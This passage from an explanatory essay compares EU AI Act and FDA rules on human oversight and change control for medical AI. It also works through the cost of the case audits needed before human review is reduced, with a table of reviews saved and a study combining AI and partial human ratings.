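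According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They will also have to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next, much like the written rule in the eighth step.

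Article 26 also requires these organisations to keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. That may be too short for an audit of misses, since a tumour that the software overlooked in January may not be found until the following year. Article 72 requires providers to have a written plan for collecting performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan.

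The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on the device and how it changes. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future updates to its AI software when it first applies for authorisation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says this can bring improvements to market much sooner if the company specifies and validates the changes, then makes them exactly as planned. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, earlier draft guidance required the protocol for evaluating changes to include metrics, a statistical analysis plan and performance targets for the revised algorithm.

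This is closer than Article 14 to the audit described here, because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before seeing the results. But a device can meet its accuracy target while the people who receive its alarms stop responding to them. The European rules cover those people more directly but do not specify a pass mark. An operator that wants to remove review needs to commit to a pass mark in advance and also account for the people who receive the alarms.

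In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Those two factors are a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand. The break-even calculation also requires the error rate and the reviewer's accuracy, since a device that acts alone where errors are serious may still be safer than a tired person.

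### When the audit costs more than the review

For a small operation, this checking can take more work than the review it is supposed to replace. If avoiding one error is worth 1,000 reviews, the initial evidence requires at least 3,000 cases without an error. A clinic that handles 2,000 cases before the next major software update will not collect enough in time.

The table assumes that people review the first 3,000 cases and then a random 2% of the rest.

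| Cases before the next major change | Initial reviews | Later reviews | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | none |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 140 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,940 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 19,940 | 98% |

The clinic in the first row should keep its reviewers, and it loses little by doing so because it has few cases to review. Ten clinics that use the same version in the same way could instead pool 300 cases each. Each clinic's own 300 cases would be enough to reveal a serious local problem but not a rare one.

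The initial reviews may also add little work, because people are already reviewing those cases during the silent run. The main drawback is the delay before the operator can start saving time. Second opinions and planted errors do add work, and using three experts for every case would triple the figures in the table.

The objection is also at odds with the argument it defends. The number of cases needed rises with the harm that an error does. If a wrong action really costs no more than five reviews, 15 clean cases are enough for the fourth step. An operator who needs 3,000 cases needs them because an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews. (Fifteen cases are enough only if the operator is right about the cost. They would not reveal a rare wrong action that does far more harm than the others.)

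Auditors can also save time within each case by having people rate only some aspects of it. Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, where a review covers ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They combined AI ratings of all ten with human ratings of only three, and predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as with human ratings of all ten. The size of the gap between AI and human ratings did not alone determine which aspects were best to ask people about, because a consistent gap, such as an AI always scoring two points too high, is easy to correct. A human rating adds much more when the AI gives every paper nearly the same score.

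In that test, a language model derived the human ratings from existing reviews, so the savings in practice would probably be smaller. An auditor would also have to judge some cases in full to find out which questions matter. After that, a physician auditing renewals might need to answer only three questions about most patients, and could check more patients in the same time.
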